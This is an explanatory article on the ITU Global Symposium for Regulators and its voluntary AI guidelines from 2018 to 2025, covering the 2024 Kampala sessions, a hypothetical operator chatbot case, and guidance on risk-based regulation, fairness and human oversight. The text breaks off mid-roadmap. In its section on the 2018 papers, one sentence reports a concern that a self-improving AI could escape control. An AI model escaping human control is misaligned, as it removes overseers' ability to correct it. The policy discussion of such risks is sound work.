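# The ITU Global Symposium for Regulators and its guidance on AI regulation

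## The symposium and its first guidance on AI, 2000–2023

The Global Symposium for Regulators (GSR) is a yearly meeting of the heads of national telecommunications regulators. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, has run it since 2000. Attending regulators endorse a short set of voluntary best practice guidelines on the year's theme. Artificial intelligence has appeared in those guidelines since 2018.

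ITU has 194 member states and three sectors, according to ITU's *Objectives and priorities for regulators in the digital era*, a set of slides from 2025. One sector coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, another sets technical standards, and the third works on development, which mostly means getting people connected. The development sector's office, the Telecommunication Development Bureau (BDT), organizes the symposium. The list of meetings in ITU's *Global Symposium for Regulators (Geneva, 2018)* begins with a "Development Symposium for Regulators" in Geneva, followed by meetings in Hong Kong, Dakar, Colombo and other cities, with none in 2006 or 2022. The guidelines are the regulators' own, although companies, investors and consumer representatives join the discussions.

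An ICT regulator is the national authority that licenses and supervises telecommunications and related information and communication technology services. Examples are the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in the United States and ANCOM in Romania. These regulators assign frequencies, set the terms on which operators connect their networks, and monitor prices and quality of service. Legislators wrote their mandates for networks and the firms that run them, so it is not obvious why the heads of these regulators would meet in Geneva for a week to discuss AI.

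*AI, Ethics and Society* (Best, 2018), a paper prepared for BDT, gives the most concrete account of how AI falls within the work ICT regulators already do. Operators hold customer data, and AI techniques can re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data, which makes the existing duty to protect subscribers harder to meet. Operators may also be best placed to detect a harmful AI system on their networks and help others respond to it. They also use AI themselves, for instance when a chatbot replaces a call centre. Best also expected many governments to eventually give their ICT regulators more direct responsibility for AI.

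### How the guidelines come about, and what force they have

The process starts with a theme. ITU's *Chairman's report* (2018) records that, at the close of that year's meeting, BDT's director Brahima Sanou invited participants to email topic proposals for the following year by the end of August. Before each meeting, contributors make written or oral submissions to an open consultation, which leads to a draft. In 2018 the chair, ANCOM's president Sorin Grindeanu, presented the draft to the regulators at the meeting. Nobody had further comments on the substance, and he declared the guidelines adopted. Sanou then handed him a copy and appointed him "Ambassador" of that year's best practices.

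Adoption therefore depended on no one objecting. Regulators with very different laws and powers all had to let the text through, which probably explains much of its wording.

The guidelines are not legally binding. In Intellectual Property Watch's *Outcome Of ITU Global Regulators Symposium* (2018), an interview given days after the meeting, Sanou called them "high-level guiding principles" for national regulators and policymakers. When asked whether there was any project to start work on international rules, he said ITU was a neutral platform for discussion and described its work on spectrum, standards and access, but named no such project. The 2018 guidelines also contain no duty to report on progress and no procedure for dealing with a country that ignores them. A guideline becomes binding only if a country writes it into its own law or licences.

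One visible channel for the GSR guidelines' influence is the ICT Regulatory Tracker, in which ITU scores national telecommunications rules for the years since 2007. Its 50 indicators fall into four groups: the regulatory authority, its mandate, the rules it applies, and the framework for competition. ITU states that they "correspond closely" to the principles in the guidelines. Scores place each country in a "generation" of regulation. In the first (G1), a public monopoly works under command and control. In the fourth (G4), regulation is integrated and based on economic and social policy goals. In the fifth (G5), the telecommunications regulator works with other agencies and a wide range of outside parties across the economy. By the end of 2018, a third of countries had reached the fourth generation. In Africa, the share of countries in the third generation had risen from 5 to 52 per cent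 in a little over ten years. Italy had the highest score in the world, at more than 97 points.

A public ranking gives governments some reason to adopt what the guidelines recommend. It is hard to say how much, since a correspondence between guidelines and indicators does not prove that either caused a reform. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre audited the Tracker and found it statistically sound. But ITU says the Tracker records whether rules exist and what features they have, not their quality or performance, so a country can rise in the ranking by adopting a rule on paper, whether or not it works. The four groups also concern telecommunications markets, so any influence the Tracker has on licensing or competition law is much weaker for AI.

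### Geneva, July 2018

More than 600 people attended GSR-18 in Geneva from 9 to 12 July 2018, under the theme "New Regulatory Frontiers". AI came up on every day for which the programme is on record, usually alongside 5G and the Internet of Things (IoT), everyday objects and sensors with a network connection.

It began on 9 July with a Global Dialogue on AI, IoT and cybersecurity. In his opening remarks, *Global Dialogue on AI, IoT and Cybersecurity*, Sanou (2018) said that GSR holds such thematic events to make sure key emerging issues get attention. According to the ITU chairman's report, participants wanted clear definitions of AI and IoT, and wanted engineers to build security into new networks from the start. They worried about automation taking jobs. They also discussed the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which had recently begun to apply, and noted that privacy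 and cybersecurity can conflict where AI is concerned. One proposal was for a "digital intelligence task force" to build digital strategy skills across regions.

The next day opened with a debate on regulation. Koushik (2018), in *Regulating The Internet And Emerging Technology*, reported a general view that AI and the internet needed some form of regulation but that rapid change made them hard to regulate in advance. Ajit Pai, then chairman of the FCC, urged "regulatory humility", arguing that governments should promote competition and let market forces work.

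That afternoon BDT held a 45-minute roundtable on "AI for Development", a series of papers it had commissioned from academics. ITU's *Reports, papers and series for discussion during GSR-18* lists four modules: an introduction, one on governance, one on ethics and society, and one on AI, IoT and security. The last three are labelled "work in progress" and carry a notice that the views in them are not necessarily those of ITU or its members.

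The governance paper, *Setting the Stage for AI Governance* (Gasser, Budish and Ashar, 2018), is the most useful to a working regulator. It advises against writing a single, all-encompassing framework for AI, at least for now, and gives three reasons. Little solid evidence existed on the effects of most AI uses. Researchers had yet to settle the right questions, such as what counts as harmful speech or how much error to accept from an automated filter. AI also already falls under existing rules for medicine, cars and personal data. The paper compares AI governance to a library in which the shelves are in place but many of the books are still being written.

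In the meantime they see four problems that regulators can work on:

- **Knowledge.** Most expertise sits in a handful of companies. Governments cannot match those salaries, but they can offer experts short "tours of duty", create posts that report directly to an agency's head, and have their own staff try out AI systems.
- **Control.** Companies also control most of the technical development, so public authorities acting alone will often fail. The remedies are joint bodies with industry and civil society, public consultation, and an agreed vocabulary, since a word like "function" means one thing to a programmer and another to a lawyer.
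- **The digital divide.** Places with good networks and plenty of data will benefit first. Regulators can push infrastructure outward, and governments can fund training and local start-ups.
- **Competition.** Firms with large datasets can lock in users and keep rivals out. Rules on data, intellectual property and the compatibility of systems can lower that barrier.

Much of this is outside a telecommunications regulator's control. Regulators do not write patent law or fund universities, and Gasser and colleagues admit that some of the relevant factors may fall outside a regulator's jurisdiction. But spectrum auctions are ordinary telecommunications decisions, and they affect who gets access to AI services at all. Gasser and colleagues cite Brazil, which in 2012 auctioned valuable mobile frequencies on condition that the winners cover rural areas, and India, which in 2016 set its auction prices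 well above market value and had trouble selling.

The most useful advice for a developing country may be to "take advantage of being a second (or third, or fourth, or…) mover". A regulator that does not yet face the pressing issues can watch what happens elsewhere before it acts. This is sensible, but it assumes that AI products reach the country later than they reach the countries it is learning from. Services delivered over the internet may reach all of them at the same time. The paper acknowledges that events like the symposium exist "to foster dialogue, not implement solutions", but argues that they are still worthwhile because regulators learn from their peers.

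Unlike Gasser and colleagues, who offer tools, Best offers questions and states that the ethics paper contains no policy prescriptions. For each of four values (work, freedom from discrimination, privacy, and peace and physical security), the paper describes what AI might endanger and what it might improve, and lists questions for regulators to ask. Some of these, such as whether to ban lethal autonomous weapons, are well outside telecommunications. Best comes close to prescribing policy in one passage, on the risk that an AI system able to improve its own learning might gain intelligence very fast and escape control. Some researchers had called for a moratorium on the relevant research, and Best judges that this and similar measures "are likely to be sensible policy responses".

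The third paper, Lee (2018), in *Report on AI and IoT in Security Aspects*, is more technical. Gyu Myoung Lee treats AI both as a defence for connected devices and as a source of new risk to the data they collect. As a defence, for example, a program can learn from a large set of emails labelled "malicious" or "safe" and then sort new ones. The paper distinguishes three things that regulators often confuse: security (keeping data confidential, intact and available), privacy (handling personal data within legal and social norms), and trust (the broader confidence that people and systems will behave as expected). Its stated aims include working out what national authorities should do to promote safe use. At the roundtable, according to Digital Watch's *Roundtable discussion* (2018), Lee spoke mainly about the need for new arrangements for sharing data.

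On 11 July, the regulators of Austria, Poland, Singapore and Mexico joined Intel, Ericsson and Orange on a panel titled "Regulation as usual for IoT, AI and 5G?" In the agenda, ITU (2018) had framed the session around connectivity, spectrum and infrastructure. The panel kept to those topics, discussing which frequency bands to release for 5G, how operators might share masts and cables, and how to draw reliable coverage maps. On AI, it noted only the importance of high-level principles for the responsible and ethical use of data. The panel favoured a change from usual regulation towards lighter, "innovative, flexible and market-driven" rules.

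A second panel discussed the regulation of algorithms, the automated procedures companies use to sort data and make decisions about customers. Its members, who included the heads of the French, Portuguese, Australian and Swedish regulators, agreed that this was a new frontier that somebody had to address. They began with the fact that operators hold a great deal of information about their users. Balancing consumers' interests against those of the companies was difficult, and the panel looked to accountability and transparency to help. The ITU report of the session contains no proposal for a specific rule, such as a right to an explanation or a duty to audit.

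### AI in the 2018 guidelines

This discussion had little effect on the text. ITU's *GSR-18 Best Practice Guidelines on New Regulatory Frontiers to Achieve Digital Transformation* (2018) mentions AI three times. Two of the mentions are introductory remarks that name it among the technologies changing society. Only the third is part of a recommendation, in which the regulators call for "addressing the enabling environment for emerging technologies" and list AI among the examples, between intellectual property rights and investment.

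The same sentence includes the qualification "as appropriate and within our respective mandates", so a regulator whose law gives it no authority over AI can comply by doing nothing, and the guidelines do not suggest that it seek such authority. The phrase "enabling environment" means that the regulators' task is to promote the technology. The guidelines do not cover discrimination by automated systems or the transparency of algorithms, although speakers had raised both that week, and they do not mention Best's moratorium. On employment, they go against the mood of the Global Dialogue by calling on regulators to spread the message that digital transformation "must not be seen as a threat to job security".

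The regulators favour "flexible light-touch" rules that are neutral between technologies. Their most specific instrument is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a firm tests a new service under relaxed or adapted rules for a limited time. The ITU text describes it more loosely, as a way to test an emerging technology "without being bound by all the regulations that would normally apply". It omits the supervision and the time limit, the parts that protect the public, so a regulator who wanted to set up a sandbox would have to look elsewhere for the design. Sandboxes are also difficult to apply to AI because they relax rules that already exist. A telecommunications regulator in 2018 could waive a licence condition or a numbering rule for a firm with an AI product, but it seldom had any rules on AI to relax.

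The 2018 text also makes general recommendations that would apply to AI. Regulators should consult the public, cooperate with consumer protection authorities and other sectors, and publish detailed data so that users can make informed choices. They should also consider frameworks for privacy and data security, again "as appropriate and within our mandate".

### Collaborative regulation, 2019

GSR-19 met in Port Vila, Vanuatu, and produced the principles on which ITU's later advice rests. They concern collaborative regulation, ITU's term for rule-making that the telecommunications regulator shares with other authorities, industry and civil society. In ITU's summary there are seven. Policy and regulation should be:

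1. holistic, combining cooperation across sectors with co-regulation (government and industry share the task) and self-regulation (industry sets its own rules);
2. based on consultation and collaboration;
3. based on evidence;
4. based on outcomes;
5. based on incentives;
6. adaptive, balanced and fit for purpose;
7. focused on building trust and engagement.

These principles describe how to make rules and leave the content of the rules open. They are therefore easy to apply to AI, which is used in banking, health and transport and so raises the question of which authority is in charge. The standard instrument for the third principle is the regulatory impact assessment, a structured estimate of a proposed rule's costs and benefits that an authority makes before adopting the rule. Such an estimate is difficult to make for AI. Gasser and colleagues had pointed out a year earlier that reliable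 measures of AI's social effects, beyond unemployment and economic output, were often unavailable.

The symposium met online in 2020 and 2021 and in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, in 2023. Meanwhile, ITU built the collaborative approach into a second scoring system, the G5 Benchmark, which covers national collaborative governance, policy design, digital development and economic policy. In its 2025 slides for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, ITU still presented the seven principles of 2019 as the way to move from the fourth generation of regulation to the fifth.

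## The 2024 guidelines and the Kampala sessions on AI

The 2024 symposium, GSR-24, took place in Kampala, Uganda, from 1 to 4 July, with the theme "Regulation for impact". According to the chairman's report, ITU's *Global Symposium for Regulators (GSR) 2024* (2024), more than 600 people from over 77 countries attended, including ten ministers and deputy ministers. George William Nyombi Thembo, head of the Uganda Communications Commission, chaired the meeting.

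The regulators adopted the 2024 voluntary guidelines on the first afternoon, at an invitation-only roundtable of agency heads. ITU's *Full Programme* (2024) puts the session on AI and robotics two days later, so the speakers' advice there could not have changed the text.

The public consultation came before the guidelines. In its *GSR-24 Best Practice Guidelines Consultation*, ITU asked contributors what challenges and opportunities "transformative technologies" bring, which measures regulators should follow, and how to encourage good behaviour by companies. The finished guidelines cover these subjects in the same order.

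ITU received a record 47 contributions. According to its list of documents, 29 came from national regulators and ministries, 14 from companies and other private bodies, and four from international organizations. The private contributors included Intel, Amazon, AT&T and GSMA, the association of mobile network operators. The national contributors ranged from India and the United Kingdom to Comoros and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Neither the United States nor China, home to most of the leading AI developers, sent a national contribution.

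Company representatives also set out a position on AI at a meeting in Kampala on 2 July. ITU reports that they backed sandboxes and global standards, both of which have counterparts in the guidelines. They also called for "dedicated institutional capacities", in other words permanent staff, to monitor AI and give guidance on it. This was more specific than anything the regulators had asked for the day before.

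### What the regulators adopted

The *GSR-24 Best practice guidelines* (2024), published on the Digital Regulation Platform, ITU's website for regulators, consist of 12 challenges, 7 opportunities, 19 measures and 4 things that regulators can encourage companies to do. Nearly all of the guidelines are about transformative technologies in general. The programme's examples of such technologies include AI, big data, blockchain, robotics, nanotechnology and quantum computing.

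The regulators mention AI in three places, as they did in 2018. They list AI bias among the challenges, as an ethical concern alongside data privacy, job displacement and the reliability of information. They also list opportunities, including that operators can use AI to plan networks and prevent fraud. Under measure 16, the only one that names AI, regulators should "foster the creation of ethical frameworks and secure standards" for transformative technologies, with attention to human-centred design and non-discrimination.

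Measure 16 covers technologies "in telecommunications/ICTs", so a bank's credit-scoring system or a hospital's diagnostic tool is probably outside it. A regulator can also "foster" a framework without writing a rule, for example by holding a workshop.

Still, the content has changed since 2018. The earlier guidelines played down the threat to jobs, whereas the 2024 text lists job displacement as a problem. The 2024 text also omits the phrase "light-touch" and the qualification that regulators act "within our respective mandates". That qualification has more or less been replaced by the second challenge on the list, which is uncertainty about sectoral regulators' roles and responsibilities.

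Most of the guidance that a regulator could use on AI is in the general measures. Measure 1 recommends regulatory sandboxes, regulatory impact assessments and horizon scanning, which means looking out for new technologies before they reach the market. The regulators describe a sandbox as "a controlled environment" in which businesses test and scale up products. This is closer to the usual meaning of the term than the 2018 wording, but they still don't specify how long a trial should last or what ends it.

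Measure 9 covers risk-based regulation, which sets stricter rules for uses of a technology that can do more harm. For example, an AI system that decides which subscribers to disconnect would face stricter rules than one that predicts when a mast needs repair. The regulators commit only to "consider employing" such principles, and they leave each country to decide which uses are high-risk.

On enforcement, measure 2 recommends rules that reward ethical conduct and deal with misconduct, backed by monitoring and supervision. Continued oversight matters for AI because an automated system can pass its tests before launch and then fail with real customers. The measure does not mention fines, audits or a power to demand information from companies.

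Several measures concern data. Regulators should ensure that privacy rules are in place (14), balance privacy and security against the free flow of data across borders (15), and collect data themselves so that they can act more effectively (6). The balance in measure 15 will matter in practice for small countries, where an operator is likely to buy its AI from a foreign supplier and send customer data abroad to use it.

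Under measure 8, regulators should align their rules with "international best practices". This can spare a small authority a lot of drafting and companies the work of adapting a product to every market. But the regulators do not say which practices they mean, so the measure does not help a country choose between a detailed law like the European Union's AI Act and a voluntary code.

Measure 19 covers training for policymakers, regulators and the public. The other measures largely depend on it, because an authority whose staff cannot test an AI system will struggle to supervise one or run a useful sandbox. The regulators list a lack of skilled people among their challenges.

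The four suggestions for companies add little on AI. Regulators can encourage firms to analyse their risks, diversify, adopt sustainable practices and invest in research. The advice on risk includes emergency plans and insurance, and seems meant to protect the business more than its customers.

### What speakers told developing countries about AI

The session on AI and robotics lasted 75 minutes. Three speakers came from national regulators: Gift Kallisto Machengete of Zimbabwe, Cristiana Camarate of Brazil and Bassam Al Sarhan of Jordan. The speakers also included John Omo of the African Telecommunications Union and Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende, who leads the AI lab at Makerere University in Kampala. Chuks Ekwueme, a Nigerian entrepreneur, brought Omeife, a humanoid robot that ITU lists among the panellists.

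ITU reports the discussion as twelve joint messages. Several concern what developing countries, "particularly in Africa", need before AI can be of much use, namely connectivity, data management systems and good data. The data should also represent the local population, since a system trained mainly on data about people elsewhere is likely to make more mistakes about local people. The panel wanted developers to build systems locally, involve the people who will use them, and make it possible to explain how a model reaches its results. Applications should fit local norms and values. Governments should support start-ups with money, infrastructure and business training.

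The panel also called for "comprehensive legislation" to address risks and safeguard users' data, and for governments to keep legal frameworks up to date. In 2018, by contrast, Gasser and colleagues had advised against a single AI framework. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because the Kampala panel did not say what a comprehensive law should contain and also asked for "flexible, forward-looking regulations".

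Another difficulty is that the panel asked for both AI that fits local values and "universally applicable" frameworks developed through international cooperation. Countries could perhaps reconcile the two by agreeing on general principles, such as transparency, and letting each state decide how to apply them. But this is harder when a local norm conflicts with a principle, for instance where custom or law treats men and women differently, and the panel's messages do not address such conflicts.

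ICT regulators can most easily follow the advice on infrastructure, because extending networks is already their job. They can do much less about the rest, since parliaments pass laws and ministries fund start-ups. Regulators can press for both, but they will mostly have to wait for those bodies to act.

Generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, got surprisingly little attention. After the meeting, BDT's director, Cosmas Luckyson Zavazava, said that participants had addressed "new developments in the field of generative AI and robotics", as IT-Online reported. Yet the term appears neither in the guidelines nor in the chairman's report. At the agency heads' roundtable, ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, said that AI had been on everybody's minds since ChatGPT "took the world by storm", and in her opening speech she raised the question of deepfakes. The programme for the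 AI session mentions "text chatbots" at the end of a list that begins with facial recognition and self-driving cars. None of the panel's twelve messages is specific to generative AI. Speakers may well have said more about it than ITU wrote down, but regulators who did not attend can learn almost nothing about it from the written record.

### Young developers and a central bank's sandbox

At a side event straight after the AI session, young African innovators presented examples of local AI development. ITU's list of documents gives their subjects. The South Sudan Robotics Club presented AI for agriculture, and William Wasswa of Mbarara University of Science and Technology in Uganda showed an AI-powered platform for cancer care. Mumbe Mwangangi, co-founder of the Kenyan company Nyansapo AI, spoke about AI-powered tools, and Eugene Kudzai Jamu of Zimbabwe's Bruteforce Engineering spoke about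 a single electronics board for all kinds of projects.

The discussion there was mostly about the money and infrastructure that innovators need to turn an idea into something that works at scale. The programme lists Jamu as sponsored by POTRAZ, the Zimbabwean regulator, which is one small example of what a regulator can do.

The next morning's session on agile regulation covered the tools in measure 1. According to the programme, ICT regulators in Colombia, Mexico, France, Thailand and Saudi Arabia had already set up sandboxes, but the example in ITU's report comes from a central bank and concerns digital finance rather than AI. The panel included Tumubweinee Twinemanzi, who is in charge of banking supervision at the Bank of Uganda. The bank's sandbox began with a hands-off approach and let digital financial services grow. Later the bank formalized the rules through the National Payment Systems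 Act, using regulatory impact assessments to weigh benefits and risks. The panel thought such assessments useful because innovators tend to look at the benefits and regulators at the risks, and an assessment makes each side consider both.

Watching first and legislating later may be harder to apply to AI than to payments, though it appeals to countries that do not yet know what rules they need. Payments were plainly a matter for the central bank, and the country eventually passed a law on them. With an AI product, it may be unclear which authority should be watching, and a law may never follow. The service may also harm people while regulators wait, as the case below is meant to illustrate.

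### An invented case: the operator's AI agent

Suppose a country of 800,000 people has no AI law, and its telecommunications regulator has 30 staff. The larger of the country's two mobile operators replaces most of its call centre with a generative AI agent that runs on a foreign supplier's servers. The agent answers questions in its own words and can change a customer's contract. Within two months, the regulator has received many complaints. The agent has quoted the wrong cancellation fee to some customers, people who write in the country's second language get worse answers, and many customers cannot reach a human.

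The wrong fees are the easiest problem. Measure 14 recommends protecting consumers and holding service providers accountable, and the operator's licence very likely contains duties on prices and complaints already. The regulator can apply these duties without referring to AI, because the operator told its customers something false and should correct the bills. The guidelines are less help if the operator replies that its supplier is at fault. They list the difficulty of assigning liability under new business models as their fifth challenge, but none of the 19 measures covers how to assign it. The regulator would have to rely on the licence, which binds the operator whichever supplier it uses.

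On language, the regulator can cite non-discrimination under measure 16 and use measure 6 to ask for figures on how often the agent gets answers wrong in each language and how often customers give up. Suppose the error rate is 4 per cent in the first language and 11 per cent in the second. The guidelines contain no threshold for deciding whether that gap is discrimination or just a new product with room to improve, and no method for setting one.

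The regulator might then follow measure 9 and sort the agent's tasks by risk. The agent could explain how to set up voicemail on its own, since this can do little harm, but a person would have to confirm riskier actions, such as changing a contract or cutting off a line. This rule is reasonable, and a regulator could derive it from the guidelines, but the regulator would have to supply all the detail.

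The regulator could also turn the service into a supervised trial under measure 1, limited to 10,000 customers for six months, with a human available on request. If the licence requires a staffed call centre, the regulator could relax that requirement in exchange for these conditions. Otherwise, the operator would gain nothing from entering a sandbox and might refuse. An impact assessment would weigh savings and shorter waiting times against wrong bills and customers left without help, and would occupy several of the 30 staff.

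Measure 17 favours industry-wide codes of conduct, and an initiative of this kind soon followed. In September 2024, GSMA launched a roadmap for the responsible use of AI by operators (Tech Africa News, 2024). The roadmap gives an operator tools to compare its current position with its ambitions, and GSMA called it the first time a whole sector had committed to a common approach to AI. The regulator could ask the operator to complete the assessment and share the result. But since the operator measures itself against its own ambitions, a good result would not prove that customers now get the right fee.

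Sending customer data abroad raises the question of which agency has authority. If the country has a data protection office, that office is probably responsible for the transfer. A consumer agency might claim the misleading answers, and the telecommunications regulator the licence. Under measure 7, they should all collaborate. An agreement on who handles which complaints would be worthwhile, but it could not give any of them powers they lack in law. If the regulator orders the operator to switch the agent off and the operator goes to court, the judge will look for that power in national law. The regulators in Kampala listed uncertainty about their own roles as a challenge, but they did not recommend that a country name a lead authority or that regulators ask their parliaments for a clearer mandate. If the country also lacks a data protection law, it should adopt one under measure 14, which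 is sound advice but would not help the regulator in time for this case.

### Are the measures too general?

One could object that a text like this is too general to apply. Few people oppose transparency, collaboration or training, and in the hypothetical case the regulator had to work out every difficult step alone.

The usual reply is that the guidelines have to suit very different countries. The same text must work for Ofcom in the United Kingdom and the regulator of Saint Kitts and Nevis, whether or not a country has a data protection authority. A precise rule would be wrong for many of them, and some would not have agreed to it. The agency heads also said they value the guidelines as they are. According to ITU, participants at the roundtable called best practices and international experience "essential to regulators' daily operations" where an authority has few resources. A short list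 with international backing can help a regulator persuade a minister or a board that a sandbox is a respectable idea. The closing release, as published by ITEdgeNews, includes a commitment to align national policies with the guidelines, but the text has no mechanism for checking whether anyone does.

This reply explains why the guidelines contain no error thresholds or list of high-risk uses. It is less convincing on who should have authority over AI, because the regulators could have described two or three ways in which countries divide that responsibility, with the advantages of each, without obliging any country to choose one. Some of the missing detail was in a longer article on AI regulation that ITU had published in May, but the guidelines do not refer readers to it.

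Brazil shows how much work it takes to turn general measures into usable rules. Its regulator, Anatel, opened a consultation on AI and connectivity in April 2024, partly to find out whether new regulation was necessary, according to Access Partnership's *Access Alert* (2024). This was before the Kampala sessions, so the guidelines did not prompt the work. Anatel then put ethical guidelines for AI in telecommunications on its agenda for 2025–2026 and held a further consultation on them, covering the whole chain of service delivery, as TÜV Rheinland's *Brazil* reports. In June 2026 it also approved a policy on its own use of AI, which its in-house research group, IA.lab, had developed, according to CADE's *Brazil's telecom regulator adopts AI governance policy for public-sector use*. Few of the small regulators that most need the guidelines are likely to have an AI research group.

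## ITU's detailed guides to AI regulation, 2024–2025

A regulator without a research group can find more detail in two long texts on the Digital Regulation Platform, a website that ITU runs with the World Bank. The platform credits both to Miriam Stankovich, a policy specialist, and names Saudi Arabia's communications regulator among its funders. The platform's *GSR-25 Best Practice Guidelines* (2025) are written in the voice of "we – the regulators", but Stankovich's texts are one author's guidance, which the regulators did not endorse.

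The earlier text, the Digital Regulation Platform's *Transformative technologies (AI) challenges and principles of regulation*, is dated 8 May 2024, about eight weeks before the Kampala symposium. The later text, the platform's *A guide towards AI collaborative frameworks*, is much longer. It probably came out in August or September 2025, since Stankovich mentions a conference held in Shanghai that July and ITU's *GSR-25* page lists the guide among the latest articles.

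### The 2024 article: three problems and a survey of national rules

Stankovich begins with business models that fall under more than one regulator. A ride-hailing company such as Uber may come under health regulators when it delivers food and under aviation regulators when it uses drones. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that Uber was a transport service because it controlled prices and matched drivers with passengers. The court classified Airbnb, whose hosts set their own prices, as an "information society service", which has fewer duties.

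Such models also make it hard to say who should pay for harm. Stankovich imagines an AI-controlled traffic light that learns to change one second earlier because this moves more cars. More drivers then run the light and crash, although no person chose the new timing. The GSR-24 guidelines list liability as a challenge but don't discuss it further. Stankovich reports that many jurisdictions lean towards strict liability for technologies such as drones and self-driving cars in public spaces. Under strict liability the victim need not prove fault, but a court still has to decide whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the operator pays.

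The second problem is data. No legal system lets anyone own raw data, so the useful question is who may see and control it. Like Best in 2018, Stankovich warns that supposedly anonymous data can be traced back to people, and adds that a postcode, gender and date of birth may be enough to identify someone. Companies can also use personal data to estimate the most each customer would pay and set individual prices, usually without the customer knowing. Telecommunications regulators, who already monitor tariffs, could investigate this pricing without a new AI law.

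The third problem is that developers train AI systems instead of programming them line by line, and often cannot explain a particular decision. Regulation, however, depends on being able to predict and check what a product does. Disclosure laws help only up to a point. For example, a 2018 New York City law set up a task force on automated decisions by city agencies but did not require anyone to disclose proprietary information.

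The article contains far more about generative AI than the record of the Kampala symposium does. Italy's data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT, then lifted the ban after its developer, OpenAI, published a new privacy notice and let users opt out of data processing. China required providers to undergo security assessments and file their algorithms with the state. The US Federal Trade Commission opened a consumer protection investigation into OpenAI. In Italy and the United States, existing authorities acted under existing law, which is encouraging for countries without an AI statute.

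Stankovich's comparison of national approaches is useful for deciding who should regulate AI. The EU chose one law for all sectors, with national supervisors and a European board. The United Kingdom gave five non-binding principles to its existing regulators, including the telecommunications regulator Ofcom, and set up a central function to coordinate them. China's internet regulator writes binding rules for particular uses of AI. A Canadian directive requires most federal agencies to complete an impact assessment for systems that make or recommend administrative decisions, and the government reviews the directive every six months.

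She does not assess which of these would suit a country with few staff. The British model looks the cheapest because it needs no new agency, but it works only if the existing regulators already have some AI expertise and firm legal powers. Many small regulators have neither.

### Four principles, and a traffic light that loses a duty

The second half of the article sets out four principles. All four have counterparts among the seven from GSR-19, but Stankovich adds examples.

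Adaptive regulation means rules that an authority can test and revise quickly. Singapore amended its road traffic law in 2017 to allow trials of self-driving vehicles and put a single agency in charge. It kept the option of changing the rules early and set them to expire after five years, which forces a review even if nobody has complained.

Outcome-focused regulation specifies the result and lets companies decide how to reach it. Stankovich contrasts a rule requiring a licence for any drone above a certain power with one that forbids flying higher than 400 feet. The second is better because it addresses the danger directly, whatever motor the drone has. A similar rule for an operator's chatbot might cap its rate of wrong answers about fees.

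Stankovich's most striking example of evidence-based regulation is restaurant inspection in Boston. The city used an algorithm that searched social media for words and ratings that predict health violations, then sent inspectors to the restaurants most likely to have them. She reports that this found 25 per cent more violations and found around 60 per cent of critical ones earlier than before. A telecommunications regulator could use customer complaints similarly, but it would still need some random checks because the data would include little about people who rarely post or complain online.

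Collaborative regulation involves companies, standards bodies and authorities from several countries. Under the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum's privacy system, businesses commit to protecting personal data they send abroad, and independent bodies enforce these commitments. Data can then move between countries that have not formally recognized each other's privacy laws. This could help a small country whose operators rely on a foreign AI supplier.

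Only the Singapore case is about regulating a product built on AI. To judge AI systems themselves, the article recommends a traffic-light scheme derived from the EU's AI Act, in which red systems are banned, yellow ones need certification or an audit, and green ones need no special checks. In Stankovich's summary of the Act, users of "limited risk" systems such as chatbots must be told that they are dealing with AI. Her traffic light loses this important requirement by putting limited risk under green. A regulator who applied it to an operator's customer service agent could approve the agent without requiring this disclosure.

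### Risk, rights and human oversight in the 2025 guide

The 2025 guide is written for governments as a whole as well as regulators. Its central comparison is between risk-based regulation, which the GSR-24 guidelines had already suggested, and rights-based regulation. A rights-based law starts from people's rights, such as privacy and equal treatment, and requires every system to respect them.

Stankovich sees proportionality as the main advantage of the risk-based approach, since small firms with harmless products face few burdens and the authority can concentrate on the rest. The approach's weakness is that people disagree about what counts as high risk. The EU regulates emotion recognition heavily, while other jurisdictions allow it with little oversight. A recruitment tool can look harmless and still shut a group of people out of jobs for years. Yadav (2025), in *The Context and Future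 of the European Union A.I. Act 2024*, likewise criticizes the Act's "rigid categorisations".

Rights-based regulation better catches harms of this kind and gives the person affected a claim. But a right to equal treatment does not specify what an engineer should build or what an inspector should measure. Stankovich recommends combining the two approaches, using risk categories to organize the work and rights to set limits on it. The AI Act already does some of this by including protections against discrimination within its risk tiers.

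The two approaches can lead to different decisions in the same case. Suppose again that an operator's AI agent gives wrong answers to 4 per cent of customers who use the country's main language and 11 per cent of those who use its second language. Under a purely risk-based approach, the regulator might consider most of the errors minor and decide not to intervene. Under a rights-based approach, the gap itself would need justification, however small the average harm.

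The guide also defines fairness in several ways that a regulator could use to measure such a gap. Demographic parity means that different groups receive similar outcomes. Equal opportunity means that equally qualified people have the same chance of a good result. Predictive parity means that the system's predictions are equally accurate for every group, a test the operator's agent would fail.

These definitions can conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 50 in one group and 30 in the other would repay it. A system that predicts repayment perfectly would approve only those 80 people. It would satisfy equal opportunity and predictive parity but fail demographic parity, because it would approve 50% of one group and 30% of the other. A regulator therefore has to choose a definition and decide how large a gap to tolerate, and the guide does not help much with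 either choice.

Stankovich describes three degrees of human oversight:

- With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, as in medical diagnosis or criminal sentencing.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. Fraud detection often works this way.
- With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes. Her example is Mayhem, a program that finds and repairs software flaws automatically.

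She advises choosing among them according to how sensitive the use is, how opaque the system is and how it affects people's rights. She also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without much thought. A tired employee who approves hundreds of decisions a day may add little protection. A regulator could check for this by asking how often reviewers overrule the system.

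### The telecommunications advice and the roadmap

There is little advice specifically for telecommunications. Regulators "may explore" updating their rules to give operators flexibility in offering AI services, while protecting fairness and access. They should encourage investment in 5G and in computing close to the user, and keep talking to companies and consumer groups. Finance regulators get more specific suggestions, including impact assessments, clear rules on liability, audits and complaint procedures. Most of these would work equally well for a telecom operator's AI agent.

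The guide's last section is a roadmap for governments with eight steps:

1. **Build awareness.** Hold workshops for ministers and members of parliament, assess the country's strengths and weaknesses, and agree on a national vision.
2. **Map who does what.** Compare agencies' mandates to find overlaps and gaps, then set up a coordinating body and an advisory forum.
3. **Look for gaps.** Measure the country against international readiness indexes, review existing laws, and check each agency's staff, skills and budget.
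4. **Write the strategy.** Draft any legislation that it needs, and include tools such as sandboxes and impact assessments.
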